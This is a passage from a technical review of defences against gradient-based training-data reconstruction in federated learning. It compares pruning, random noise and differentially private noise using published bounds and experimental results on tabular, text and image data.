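- tr J_F(x) is the sum of the Fisher information about each value. For Gaussian noise, it adds up the squared sensitivity of every gradient entry to every input value and divides the total by σ².
- J_P is the information the attacker has before seeing the update, and λ(J_P) is its largest eigenvalue, the amount of information in the direction the attacker knows best. It is zero if all inputs seem equally likely and grows as the attacker's expectations narrow.

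(The paper's appendix labels λ as the smallest eigenvalue, but the proof works only with the largest.)

If the attacker has no prior knowledge, the bound for the four inputs is 16/100 = 0.16, or 0.04 per input, as before. If the attacker expects each input to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, this adds 1/0.3² ≈ 11 to the information about each input. The bound then falls to about 0.028 per input, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17.

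When prior knowledge is negligible, doubling σ quadruples the guaranteed error. The guarantee disappears as σ approaches zero, so pruning has none. Chen and colleagues point out that pruning adds no randomness, so exact recovery remains possible in theory as long as more gradient entries survive than the input has values. Even 99.9% pruning can leave enough entries, as it does in Melas-Kyriazi and Wang's CIFAR-10 network. Pruning may still defeat every attack tried so far, but the bound does not rule out a successful attack in the future.

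Noise provides a real guarantee, but often a weak one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight. One reason is that it assumes the attacker knows every direction as well as the best-known one. In natural images, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so an attacker can predict fine speckle very accurately but overall brightness hardly at all. Because the bound treats both as equally predictable, it may fall close to zero even when a good reconstruction is impossible. It also applies only to squared error, not to whether the reconstructed image is recognisable.

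*Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) applies the bound to a mixed defence, in which the client encrypts part of a noisy update. It finds that the guaranteed error rises as the client encrypts a larger share of the update.

### Noise on tabular data

The most encouraging experiment is in *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023), which attacks models trained on tables of personal records. The attack, also called TabLeak, repeats the gradient-matching search 30 times from different starting points and combines the results. The paper counts a category as recovered if it is exactly right and a number if it is close enough, within about four years for age.

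Their main dataset was Adult, a set of census records with 14 fields each. They attacked batches of 32 records on an untrained network with two hidden layers, and gave the attacker the true labels.

| Noise σ | Fields recovered by TabLeak | Fields recovered by the attack of Geiping and colleagues | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 66.6% | 84.6% |
| 0.001 | 75.4% | 64.1% | 84.5% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 46.6% | 84.4% |
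| 0.1 | 41.3% | 38.6% | 84.1% |

Guessing from how common each value is, without looking at the update, recovers 58.0% of the fields. Noise with σ = 0.01 therefore reduced TabLeak to the level of guessing and lowered the model's accuracy by 0.2 points. At σ = 0.1, the model's accuracy fell by half a point and the attack did much worse than guessing.

A score below the guessing rate shows that this attack failed, but the update may still have held information about the data. An attacker who knew how common each value was could score 58% by guessing. An average can also hide fields that the attacker recovers reliably. Without noise, at a batch size of 128, TabLeak recovered 71.4% of all fields but more than 93% of the quarter of fields on which its repeated searches agreed most. Vero and colleagues do not report that breakdown for noisy updates.

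The small loss of accuracy may be specific to the Adult dataset. In a separate test, a simple linear model reached 84.7% accuracy on the same data, so the task hardly needs a neural network, and considerable damage to the network might not show up in its accuracy. Smaller batches also needed more noise. Vero and colleagues did not use clipping, and say the defence therefore has no theoretical guarantee. They call the result promising but expect the loss of utility to limit such methods in practice.

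### Noise on text

Language models seem to need much less noise per entry. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack that works out which words could have produced the gradient, assembles them into candidate sentences, and keeps the sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. In an exploratory test, Li and Li added Gaussian noise to gradients from GPT-2, an early language model, computed on one film review at a time. They scored the reconstructions by ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap and gives 100 for a perfect match.

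| Noise σ | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 (overlap in word pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 78.1 | 72.8 |
| 0.00005 | 55.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.0001 | 26.7 | 16.6 |
| 0.0005 | 9.6 | 1.9 |

The largest σ here is 200 times smaller than the largest in the TabLeak experiment, but the total noise is much closer in size because GPT-2 has far more weights. The length of the noise vector is about σ times the square root of the number of weights. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, σ = 0.0005 gives a length of about 5.6. For the network in the TabLeak experiment, which has roughly 21,000 weights, σ = 0.1 gives about 14.

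Li and Li used neither clipping nor privacy accounting, and they did not measure how well GPT-2 would train with this noise. They also warn that the noise may cause the attack to discard the correct words in its first stage. An attack that filtered words less strictly might recover more from the same update.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model with 160 million weights. Without a defence, the attack recovered 100 of 128 texts word for word. Gaussian noise reduced this to zero at every level tested, while clipping alone made no difference. The single-neuron example suggests why clipping can fail. Clipping scales all five numbers by the same factor, so dividing four of them by the fifth still returns x. These results count only exact matches, so a text recovered with one wrong word counts as a success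 for the defence.

### Noise on images

Low-rank adaptation reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a large pretrained model. Clients freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, so the server receives far fewer gradient entries. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked vision transformers, a type of image network, that clients had adapted in this way. Their attacker uses a pretrained image generator to search for the clients' images. The server also adds trainable position parameters to each layer, which reveal where each part of an image belongs. Adding these parameters requires more power than the usual honest-but-curious server has.

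Without a defence, the attack on single CIFAR-10 photographs reached an SSIM of 0.79. Clipping alone left it at 0.77. Noise with σ = 0.01 reduced it to 0.31, and noise with σ = 0.1 reduced it to 0.03. At σ = 0.01 the scores varied widely between images, so some photographs were probably much better protected than others.

Badiya and colleagues also combined noise with clipping, which gave an SSIM of 0.03, but they clipped after adding the noise. A differential privacy guarantee requires clipping first, so the combination doesn't provide one. When they trained models with these defences, stronger perturbation reduced both leakage and accuracy.

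The loss was about 18 points at σ = 0.01 in the image experiments of Xue and colleagues, and 31 points at σ = 0.1 in those of Zhu and colleagues. A loss of half a point is therefore unlikely to be usual, though it may be typical of small networks on easy tabular tasks.

### Noise without a privacy guarantee

The main objection to random noise is that it has no differential privacy guarantee at any σ. Such a guarantee limits how much any one example can change the probability of the server receiving any given update. Without clipping, one example can change the update by any amount, so noise of a fixed size cannot always hide the change.

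In the single-neuron example, suppose the model gets x badly wrong, so that the neuron's error is 5 instead of 0.5. All five gradients become ten times larger, but σ stays at 0.1. The error on each recovered input shrinks to between 0.020 and 0.027, and the reconstruction improves from 12.8 to about 33 decibels. Unusual examples, such as a patient with a rare condition, often produce the largest gradients, so fixed noise tends to protect them least.

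Repeated participation weakens the protection further. The server could choose correctly between the two candidate inputs 69% of the time after one noisy update. If the client sends 16 updates computed on the same example, each with fresh noise, the figure rises to 98%. Privacy accounting tracks this accumulation, and a client that adds random noise without it has no record of how much it has revealed.

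*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data, raises the same objection to noise without clipping. It also reports an attack that tried to identify which of ten clients had sent an update. The attack succeeded almost every time without a defence. Clipping alone reduced its success rate to 13%, close to chance, and adding noise brought no further improvement.

One argument for random noise is that differential privacy guarantees more than is needed to prevent reconstruction. The guarantee is usually read as protection against membership inference, in which the attacker already has a candidate example and tests whether it was in the training data. In reconstruction, the attacker has to produce the example itself. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) explains that a successful reconstruction also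 establishes membership for every example it outputs, but that successful membership inference does not, in general, make reconstruction possible.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) shows that differential privacy can protect much better against reconstruction than against membership inference. At a privacy budget of ε = 2, an attacker may be able to infer membership correctly up to 88% of the time, which is little protection. But if the secret is a number between 0 and 100, such as an age, any unbiased estimate the attacker makes must have a standard deviation of nearly 20. For comparison, always guessing 50 would give a typical error of 29 if all ages were equally common.

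*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) also finds that values of ε too large to prevent membership inference can still prevent accurate reconstruction, even by an attacker who knows every training example except the target. According to *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023), the larger ε means less noise and a more accurate model. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) gives a case in which the dataset must grow with the number of attributes to resist membership inference, but not to prevent reconstruction.

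This reply justifies adding less noise, but not necessarily omitting clipping. The calculations that start from ε assume a differential privacy guarantee, which in practice usually means clipping the gradients. Chen and colleagues' bound applies without clipping, but it covers the average over all examples, so it could hold even if a few of them leak almost completely.

Fisher information can also give a separate figure for each example. Guo, Karrer and colleagues found that this figure closely tracked how vulnerable each example was to reconstruction. But calculating it requires the sensitivity of every gradient entry to every input value. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing all these sensitivities for a small colour photograph would take about 3,000 times the memory of the model, so they approximate them from a few random directions. A client that used this method would know much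 more about its own risk, but would lose much of the simplicity that made random noise attractive.

The reply is also weaker for some kinds of data. Reconstructing a photograph means finding thousands of unknown values. But if an attacker knows all of a patient's record except a yes-or-no test result, reconstruction means choosing between two candidates, which is no harder than the strongest form of membership inference. A formal guarantee may therefore matter most for the tabular data on which random noise performed best.

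## The case for differential privacy noise

With random noise, an unusual example can change the update by more than the noise can hide, and no one tracks how much a client reveals over many updates. Differential privacy noise solves both problems. The client clips its gradients so that no example can change the update by more than a fixed amount, sets the noise in proportion to that amount, and adds up the privacy loss over all of training.

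### Defining differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in a single entry, such as a hospital's records with and without one patient. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets A and A′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(A) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely with the patient's record as without it. An attacker who starts with even odds that the record is in the data can become at most 62% sure. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, and the attacker could become 99.97% sure. A δ above zero allows a small probability of exceeding the limit. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, follow common practice and set δ to 0.00001.

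An entry can be one training example (example-level privacy) or one client's whole dataset (client-level privacy), depending on where the system clips and adds noise.

The noise has to be large compared with the effect of one entry. The sensitivity of a calculation is the greatest distance that adding or removing one entry can move its result. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so the client imposes one by replacing each gradient g with

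ḡ = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

A gradient shorter than the clipping bound C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C. The sum of the clipped gradients then has sensitivity C, and the client adds Gaussian noise of size σ = zC to each entry. For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula says that this is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

z > √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

### The five numbers again

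In the single-neuron example, the client's update was (0.45, 0.05, 0.30, 0.15) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, with a norm of 0.753. Clipping to C = 0.5 multiplies all five numbers by 0.664, which gives

(0.299, 0.033, 0.199, 0.100) and 0.332.

As noted earlier, division still returns x after clipping, so clipping alone does not hide it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, reach the same conclusion for an attack on two-layer networks, because the attack's error bound is identical with and without clipping. They also used this attack to recover the internal features of single photographs from a ResNet-18, and the error was 0.171 without a defence and 0.173 at each of three clipping bounds.

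Clipping limits the damage from unusual examples. When noise was added without clipping, a gradient ten times larger made the reconstruction far more accurate. Clipping scales the larger gradient down to exactly the same five numbers as before, so the noise hides it equally well.

For one release at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives z ≈ 9.7, so σ ≈ 4.8. The noise is about 15 times larger than the largest clipped entry, 0.33, so division no longer recovers the example. The server in the previous section, which had narrowed the example down to two candidates, could pick the right one 69% of the time at σ = 0.1. With differential privacy noise, it would be right 50.3% of the time. Even for the most dissimilar pair of examples, the figure could not exceed 54%, because no two clipped gradients can be more than 1 apart.

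### How a model can still learn

An update with this much noise is almost useless by itself. But if 10,000 clients each add independent noise, the noise in their average is 100 times smaller, about 0.05 per entry, so a shared entry of 0.33 stands out. With only 100 clients, the noise would be 0.48, still larger than the shared entry. Averaging helps both training and privacy because it preserves what many examples share while losing the details of individual examples.

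Noise is a bigger problem in real networks than in this example. Clients' gradients only partly align, and clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, however many entries it has. A gradient of length 0.5 spread evenly over a million weights has entries of 0.0005, while the noise on each entry stays at 4.8. Large networks therefore need more averaging, over more examples or more steps.

A client with many examples can do some of the averaging before it adds any noise. The standard algorithm for this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each step, the client picks a random batch, computes and clips a separate gradient for every example, adds up the results, and adds noise once to the sum:

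w ← w − (η/b) · (Σ ḡ + zC·ξ),

where b is the expected batch size and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. With a batch of 10,000, the same z and C put noise of only 0.0005 on each entry of the average. The price is the extra computation for per-example gradients, and few clients hold that many examples.

### Counting the loss over many rounds

Each release uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the basic composition theorem, the losses add up, so 100 releases, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, are together (50, 0.001)-differentially private. This bound is correct but pessimistic, because it counts the worst-case loss for every release.

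A tighter method, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), describes the loss by a single number ρ, which limits a family of distances between the output distributions with and without the entry. One release with Gaussian noise costs ρ = 1/(2z²), and these costs also add up. A total of ρ then implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

In the example, each release has a privacy loss of about 0.0053, so the total for 100 releases is 0.53. For the same noise, this accounting gives ε ≈ 5.5 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 50 from simple addition.

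Random sampling reduces the privacy loss further. If each example enters a batch with probability q, and the attacker cannot tell which ones did, most steps reveal nothing about any given example. A step with a privacy loss of ε when every example is used then has a loss of only ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). At q = 1%, a loss of 0.5 falls to about 0.0065. A federated server knows which clients it selected, so only the client's own random choice of examples reduces the privacy loss against the server.

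### Protection against future attacks

Any calculation on the output of a differentially private procedure has the same guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. The server can therefore average, compress or store noisy updates without weakening the guarantee.

The main argument for differential privacy noise is that its guarantee covers any calculation on the noisy update, including a reconstruction attack. A better optimiser, a pretrained image generator or a faster computer may help the attacker use what the update reveals, but cannot push the attacker's odds past the limit set by ε and δ. The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other training example. Neither pruning nor unclipped noise sets such a limit for each example.

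The privacy guarantee covers only the releases that the accounting includes. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, point out that choosing a learning rate by trial runs on the private data also leaks information. If the attacker can observe those runs, ten of them add as much privacy loss as ten training runs. Researchers usually leave this loss out of their accounting, as Bourne and Allison do in their own results. The omission is harder to justify in federated learning, because the server would normally see the trial runs.

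### From a budget to a reconstruction error

A privacy budget doesn't directly measure how closely an attacker could reconstruct a photograph. Two papers from 2022 examined what a given budget implies for reconstruction.

Guo, Karrer and colleagues bounded the attacker's average error. For values that each lie in a range of width r, they showed that the mean squared error is at least

r² / (4(e^ε − 1)),

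where ε is the budget under a related definition, Rényi differential privacy. This is where the typical error of nearly 20 years for an age between 0 and 100 comes from, at ε = 2. The bound shrinks exponentially: at ε = 8 it guarantees an error of only 0.9 years. It also covers only unbiased attackers. Bourne and Allison show how misleading this can be. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the paper's Fisher information bound put the mean squared error above 1 for every training image. Yet an attacker who ignores the model and guesses mid-grey for every pixel can never have an error above 0.25.

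Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, instead bounded the probability that an attacker gets within a chosen distance of the true example. Their bound limits how far the release can raise this probability above the chance of success by guessing. In the simplest case, with δ = 0, the chance rises by a factor of at most e^ε. If guessing succeeds one time in a million, an attacker at ε = 8 succeeds at most 0.3% of the time. The bound also covers biased attackers, but using it requires estimating the chance of a lucky guess, which is difficult for photographs or text. In 2023, Hayes, Balle and Mahloujifar tightened the bound for DP-SGD.

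### A threshold set by the data's dimension

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, find that reconstructing an example made up of d values becomes possible when the privacy budget ρ is about as large as d.

Their attacker knows the training settings and every example except the target. Half of the result is a proof that reconstruction fails when ρ is small, whatever attack or zCDP procedure is involved. The output can carry at most ρ nats of information about the target (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An accurate reconstruction requires a certain amount of information, which grows with the attacker's initial uncertainty. Together, these facts give

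E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1 / 2πe) · exp( (2/d)(h(x′) − ρ) ),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x′ is the example rescaled so that its values have a mean square of 1. The differential entropy h(x′) measures how uncertain the attacker is about x′ beforehand.

If the values are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the right-hand side simplifies to e^(−2ρ/d). For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072. A budget of ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to ρ ≈ 1.05, which guarantees an error of at least 99.9% of the error from guessing zero everywhere. The guaranteed error falls to 14% at ρ = d and 0.2% at ρ = 3d. But reaching ρ = d would require an ε of about 3,450, far beyond any budget that would protect against membership inference.

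The other half of the result is an attack that succeeds when ρ is much larger than d. It applies to a linear regression model that the owner trains to completion and then protects by adding noise once to the final weights. At the exact optimum, the gradients of all the examples and of the regularisation term (a penalty on large weights) add up to zero. The attacker calculates every term except the target example's gradient, then finds that gradient by subtraction. In a linear model the gradient is a multiple of the input, so it leaks the input just as it does in the single neuron. The attacker has only the noisy weights, so the reconstruction is inexact. For suitable training settings, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that its relative squared error, up to the target's sign and scale, is at most a constant times d/ρ.

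In tests of the attack on photographs of elephants and pandas, the error curves for different resolutions nearly coincided when plotted against ρ/d, as the theory predicts.

Real images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If the data lie in a space of only s dimensions and the attacker knows that space, the threshold falls from d to s. For a record with ten effective dimensions, ρ = 10 corresponds to ε ≈ 31, a privacy budget that some experiments use. A large ε may therefore be adequate for detailed photographs but unsafe for short medical records.

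The successful attack is against the final model and covers only linear regression. The impossibility proof is more general because it also applies to a server that reads the updates, provided that ρ includes the privacy loss from every update the server receives.

### A bound for attackers who see every update

Bourne and Allison deal with the updates directly. Their attacker sees the weights after every step of DP-SGD, so it can work out every noisy batch update. It also knows all the other training examples and the distribution they came from. An honest-but-curious server has no more information than this if the client adds the noise itself and keeps its choice of examples secret.

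They begin by limiting how much information all the updates together carry about one example. Each step adds at most

KL( (1 − q)·N(0, z²) + q·N(1, z²) ‖ N(0, z²) ),

where N(m, z²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation z, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If every example takes part in every step, so that q = 1, this equals 1/(2z²), which is the cost ρ from the accounting above. One release in the five-number example therefore reveals at most 0.008 bits, and sampling 1% of the examples at random would reduce that about 10,000 times. Neither the size of the network nor the clipping bound appears in the formula, so a client can work out the limit before training.

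The second quantity is how uncertain the attacker is before seeing any updates. Bourne and Allison estimate this from a sample of images and use a value they are 95% confident is not too high. They convert the two quantities into a minimum error, much as Cairney-Leeming and colleagues do. Entropy is hard to estimate for thousands of pixels at once, so they mix each image's values and split the result into blocks of at most 32 numbers.

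They express the minimum error as a share of the error from always guessing the average image. A value of 1 would mean that the updates did not help the attacker. At ε = 8, the guaranteed share was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, it was still 0.51 at ε = 16. A model trained at that ε to classify the faces as male or female was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below a model trained without differential privacy. When they measured error by LPIPS, the perceptual scale, the guaranteed share was 0.59. At ε = 32, the guaranteed share fell to between 0.13 and 0.19.

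The bound at ε = 16 doesn't rule out a recognisable face. A share of 0.51 permits an average reconstruction of about 17.1 decibels, while guessing the average face scores about 11.3. The attack of Geiping and colleagues averaged 13.95 decibels on a trained network and produced recognisable pictures, although scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable.

Actual attacks are probably further from success than the bound suggests. Bourne and Allison tested a strong attack on a linear model chosen to leak as much as possible, and the attack's average error stayed above the bound. They attribute much of the gap to their use of blocks, because the calculation treats each block as receiving all the leaked information when the blocks actually share it. This also explains why their guarantee has faded by ε = 32, even though the threshold for 3,072 independent values is in the thousands.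 Photographs become recoverable at a privacy budget somewhere between these two values, depending on how predictable the photographs are.

Their bound is an average over the population, so an attacker could reconstruct some individuals' data much more accurately than the average. Differential privacy still limits what the attacker can learn about each person, but at ε = 16 that limit is extremely loose.

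### Is the guarantee stricter than necessary?

Liu and colleagues object that differential privacy is stricter than necessary for protecting against reconstruction. They add that earlier reconstruction bounds assume an attacker who knows all but one of the examples, whereas a federated server normally doesn't know that much.

Their clearest case is a linear model with squared loss, where they say that the server may observe only the sum of the inputs in a batch. With x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and a second example (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), it would receive

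(1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9).

The sum of two inputs satisfies no differential privacy guarantee, because removing one of them is certain to change it. But infinitely many pairs of inputs have the same sum, so the server cannot recover either input unless, as Liu and colleagues note, it has specific prior knowledge.

They also show that, for a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, a noise variance proportional to m·ln(1/δ)/ε is enough for differential privacy, but they argue that this much noise would make the gradient useless.

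The example proves that an update can be safe without being differentially private, but that safety depends on what the attacker doesn't know. A server that knows the second input can subtract it and obtain x exactly. If the inputs are yes-or-no answers, a sum of 2 reveals that both patients answered yes, and a sum of 0 that both answered no. The server may also receive one sum that includes a particular patient and a later one that doesn't, and the difference between them is that patient's record. Deeper networks send many differently weighted sums at once. One attack that Liu and colleagues test uses these sums to separate the mixed inputs, much as software can separate several voices recorded by several microphones.

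The result about lost utility is weaker than it looks. It shows that a certain amount of noise is sufficient, but not that this much is necessary. It also concerns unclipped gradients, whose sensitivity grows with the width of the network. Clipping stops that growth, but utility remains a concern because each entry of a clipped gradient is smaller in a wider network, so the noise does more harm there.

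If membership isn't sensitive, a client can meet part of this objection by choosing a larger ε while keeping the clipping, the noise and the accounting. It can use the reconstruction bounds to judge how large ε should be. A bound that holds against an attacker who knows everything except the data being reconstructed also holds against a less informed server. Meeting that bound may take more noise than is needed against such a server, but Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave less informed attackers to future work.

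### Differentially private training under attack

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested how DP-SGD affects model performance and gradient leakage. For the performance test, they trained three models to tell photographs of hot dogs from those of other food. They trained a small network from scratch, and only the last layer of two large pretrained networks, ResNet50 and DINOv2. They ran each experiment ten times with C = 1.2. For comparison, they included PDP-SGD, which adds a penalty to the loss instead of using clipping and noise.

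| Training method | Small network | ResNet50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 58.4% | 88.6% | 97.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 25 | 59.8% | 86.8% | 96.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 50 | 58.8% | 86.6% | 96.8% |
| PDP-SGD | 61.4% | 89.2% | 97.6% |

DP-SGD at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for ResNet50 and by only 0.8 points for DINOv2. Training only the last layer helps because far fewer weights receive noise, and DINOv2's pretrained features already separate the two classes well. The small network's accuracy was never much above the 50% expected from guessing, so it is a poor test of how much DP-SGD reduces accuracy.

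For the leakage test, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues switched to handwritten digits and a small network. They ran a gradient-matching attack for 200 iterations, starting from weights on which they knew the attack was stable. Without a defence, the reconstruction was recognisable and its SSIM was close to 1. With DP-SGD, the attack returned only noise at ε = 8, which they present as representative of the budgets they tried. With PDP-SGD, the reconstruction was practically identical to the undefended one.

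Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues treat the failure of PDP-SGD as a warning that a method can satisfy the formal definition and still not stop an attack. There is a simpler explanation. The loss they used adds the penalty

κ · Σ θᵢ²xᵢ²,

where θᵢ is a weight, xᵢ is its input and κ is 0.0001 at their settings. The penalty contains no random noise. A calculation without randomness cannot be differentially private unless its output ignores the data, so this version of PDP-SGD has no guarantee that could have failed. The change to the gradient is also tiny. In the single-neuron example, a weight of 1 with an input of 0.9 would have its gradient changed from 0.45 to 0.4502.

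The success of DP-SGD is less conclusive. The attack was an early form of gradient matching that often failed to converge even without a defence, and it was not adapted to the noise. The test used a single, centrally trained model. Accuracy and leakage were also measured on different models and datasets, so the 0.8-point loss for DINOv2 does not measure how much accuracy was lost to get the protection seen on the digits.

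## Where and when the perturbation is applied

DP-SGD adds noise during every training step, while clients usually apply pruning, quantisation and random noise once, to the finished update. This timing hardly matters against an attacker who sees only what the client sends. But an attacker who can read gradients before the client alters them is unaffected by the defence, however strong it is.

### Three places where gradients can leak

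In their 2023 study of distributed training, Wei and colleagues distinguish three points where gradients can leak. They assume that clients encrypt their data in storage and their updates in transit, so an attacker can read gradients only while a machine is working with them.

1. At the server, the attacker reads each client's update before the server combines it with the others.
2. At the client after local training, the attacker reads the finished update before the client encrypts and sends it.
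3. Inside local training, the attacker reads the gradient of a single example before the client uses it to change the weights.

An attacker learns the most at the third point. Suppose the client in the single-neuron example trains on x and the second example, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), in one batch. The server receives the average gradient and can recover only the midpoint of the two examples. An attacker inside local training sees two separate weight gradients, (0.45, 0.05, 0.30, 0.15) and (0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.30), each with a bias gradient of 0.5, and recovers both examples exactly. Extra local steps don't protect the client either, because this attacker can always read the gradient of a single step.

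Compression and random noise do not protect this third point, because clients usually apply them after local training. They protect the first point, and also the second if the attacker gains access after the client has altered the update. Differential privacy noise protects the same two points when the client adds it to the finished update. The client has to add noise at every local training step to protect the third point as well.

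When the server adds the noise, it first receives the updates unaltered, so an honest-but-curious server can read them as they arrive. Wei and colleagues count such noise as protection at the server, but it works only against an intruder who reads the updates after the server has added it.

Server-side noise is more useful against people who see only the combined model, such as the other clients. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* describes an attack in which one client recovers other clients' text. The attack recovered the same amount of text at all 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates tested, so clients cannot count on local training to obscure the data in their updates.

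### How realistic is an attacker inside the client?

A program that can read gradients in a phone's memory during training could probably read the training examples too, because the phone has to decrypt them to compute the gradients. Wei and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker cannot access the examples before the network processes them. That assumption leaves a narrow set of cases, such as training software that writes gradients to an unprotected log.

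A second 2023 paper with the same first author, *Model Cloaking against Gradient Leakage* by Wei, Chow and colleagues, drops the inside attacker and considers only attacks at the server. It assumes that the local data are secure and that nothing on the client is spying on them, and describes this assumption as weak.

The third leak point is therefore a minor reason to add noise during local training. A better reason is that the client computes its finished update from noisy gradients, so the noise can also hide individual examples from the server.

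### Testing each placement

Wei and colleagues compare three ways of placing differential privacy noise. Fed-SDP adds it to each client's finished update, either at the server or at the client, and gives client-level privacy. Fed-CDP, from *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021), clips each example's gradient and adds noise to it in every local step. It does this separately for each layer, as soon as the client has computed that layer's gradient, because noise in one layer does not protect the others. Fed-αCDP, the new method in the 2023 study, also works on each example's gradient but adjusts the noise to the size of the current gradients.

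The attack targeted 100 clients at the first local step, when gradients tend to reveal the most. It was an efficient form of gradient matching that starts from a patterned image, and it was stopped after 300 iterations. The table gives the average reconstruction error on MNIST.

| Defence | At the server | At the client, after training | Inside local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.0008 |
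| Fed-SDP, noise added by the server | 0.699 | 0.155 | 0.0008 |
| Fed-SDP, noise added by the client | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.0008 |
| Quantile clipping | 0.411 | 0.511 | 0.125 |
| AdaClip | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.247 |
| Fed-αCDP with decaying noise | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

The attack failed wherever the error was 0.699 or more and succeeded everywhere else, usually within nine iterations. Server-side noise therefore stopped the attack only at the first point, client-side noise stopped it at the first two, and per-example noise stopped it at all three. Results on LFW, a set of face photographs, followed the same pattern.

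If pixel values run from 0 to 1, errors of 0.699 and 0.937 are both worse than guessing mid-grey everywhere, which gives at most 0.5 on this measure. The difference between them is then weak evidence for Wei and colleagues' view that Fed-αCDP, which has the larger error, gives stronger protection.

Adding noise per example is not always enough to stop the attack. The test of per-example noise covered only the version of Fed-CDP that starts with extra noise and reduces it over time. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary Fed-CDP did not always prevent leakage when its settings were chosen for accuracy.

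Quantile clipping and AdaClip, which adjust the clipping during training to preserve accuracy, leaked at all three points. They reached 97.6% and 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, close to the 98.0% of training without privacy. Wei and colleagues think these methods probably add too little noise early on, because a lower clipping bound also means less noise. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the attack targeted the first local step, before either method had had much time to lower its bound.

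### Accuracy and computing time

For the accuracy tests, Wei and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients, with 100 taking part in each round. They used a clipping bound of C = 4 and a noise multiplier of z = 6.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LFW | Time per local step (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 6.8 ms |
| Fed-SDP (client-level noise) | 92.8% | 62.7% | 63.5% | 6.9 ms |
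| Fed-CDP (per-example noise) | 95.6% | 63.3% | 64.9% | 22.4 ms |
| Fed-αCDP (adaptive noise) | 97.9% | 64.5% | 68.3% | 23.0 ms |

Per-example noise made each local step 3.3 times slower on MNIST and four times slower on CIFAR-10, because the client has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every example. Adding noise to the finished update took almost no extra time.

Fed-CDP was more accurate than Fed-SDP at a similar privacy budget (ε = 0.823 and 0.854 respectively on MNIST). But Fed-SDP's budget covers the privacy of a client's entire dataset, while Fed-CDP's covers only that of a single example.

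Wei and colleagues argue that per-example noise also gives client-level privacy, because the privacy losses from all the local steps add up to a loss for the whole update. That sum covers the effect of one example over many steps, not of replacing all 500 of a client's examples at once. The standard rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of examples that change, which raises it from 0.823 to more than 400.

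The Fed-SDP figures also need caution. *Model Cloaking* describes the same datasets, number of clients and noise settings, but reports accuracies of only 77.9% on MNIST, 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 21.2% on LFW. The two setups must have differed somehow, perhaps in how the code scaled the noise. The lower figures are easier to believe, because if 100 clients each add noise of size zC = 24 to every weight, their average still has noise of 2.4 per weight, while a whole clipped update has a norm of at most 4. The apparent advantage of per-example noise over client-level noise is therefore uncertain.

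### Does adaptive noise keep its privacy guarantee?

Fed-αCDP has the best accuracy because it adds less noise as training goes on. The client sets the noise to z times S, the largest clipped gradient norm in the current batch, instead of z times the clipping bound C. Gradients usually shrink during training, so S shrinks too. The difference is greatest when C is much too large. At C = 32, Fed-αCDP reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 24.8% for Fed-CDP.

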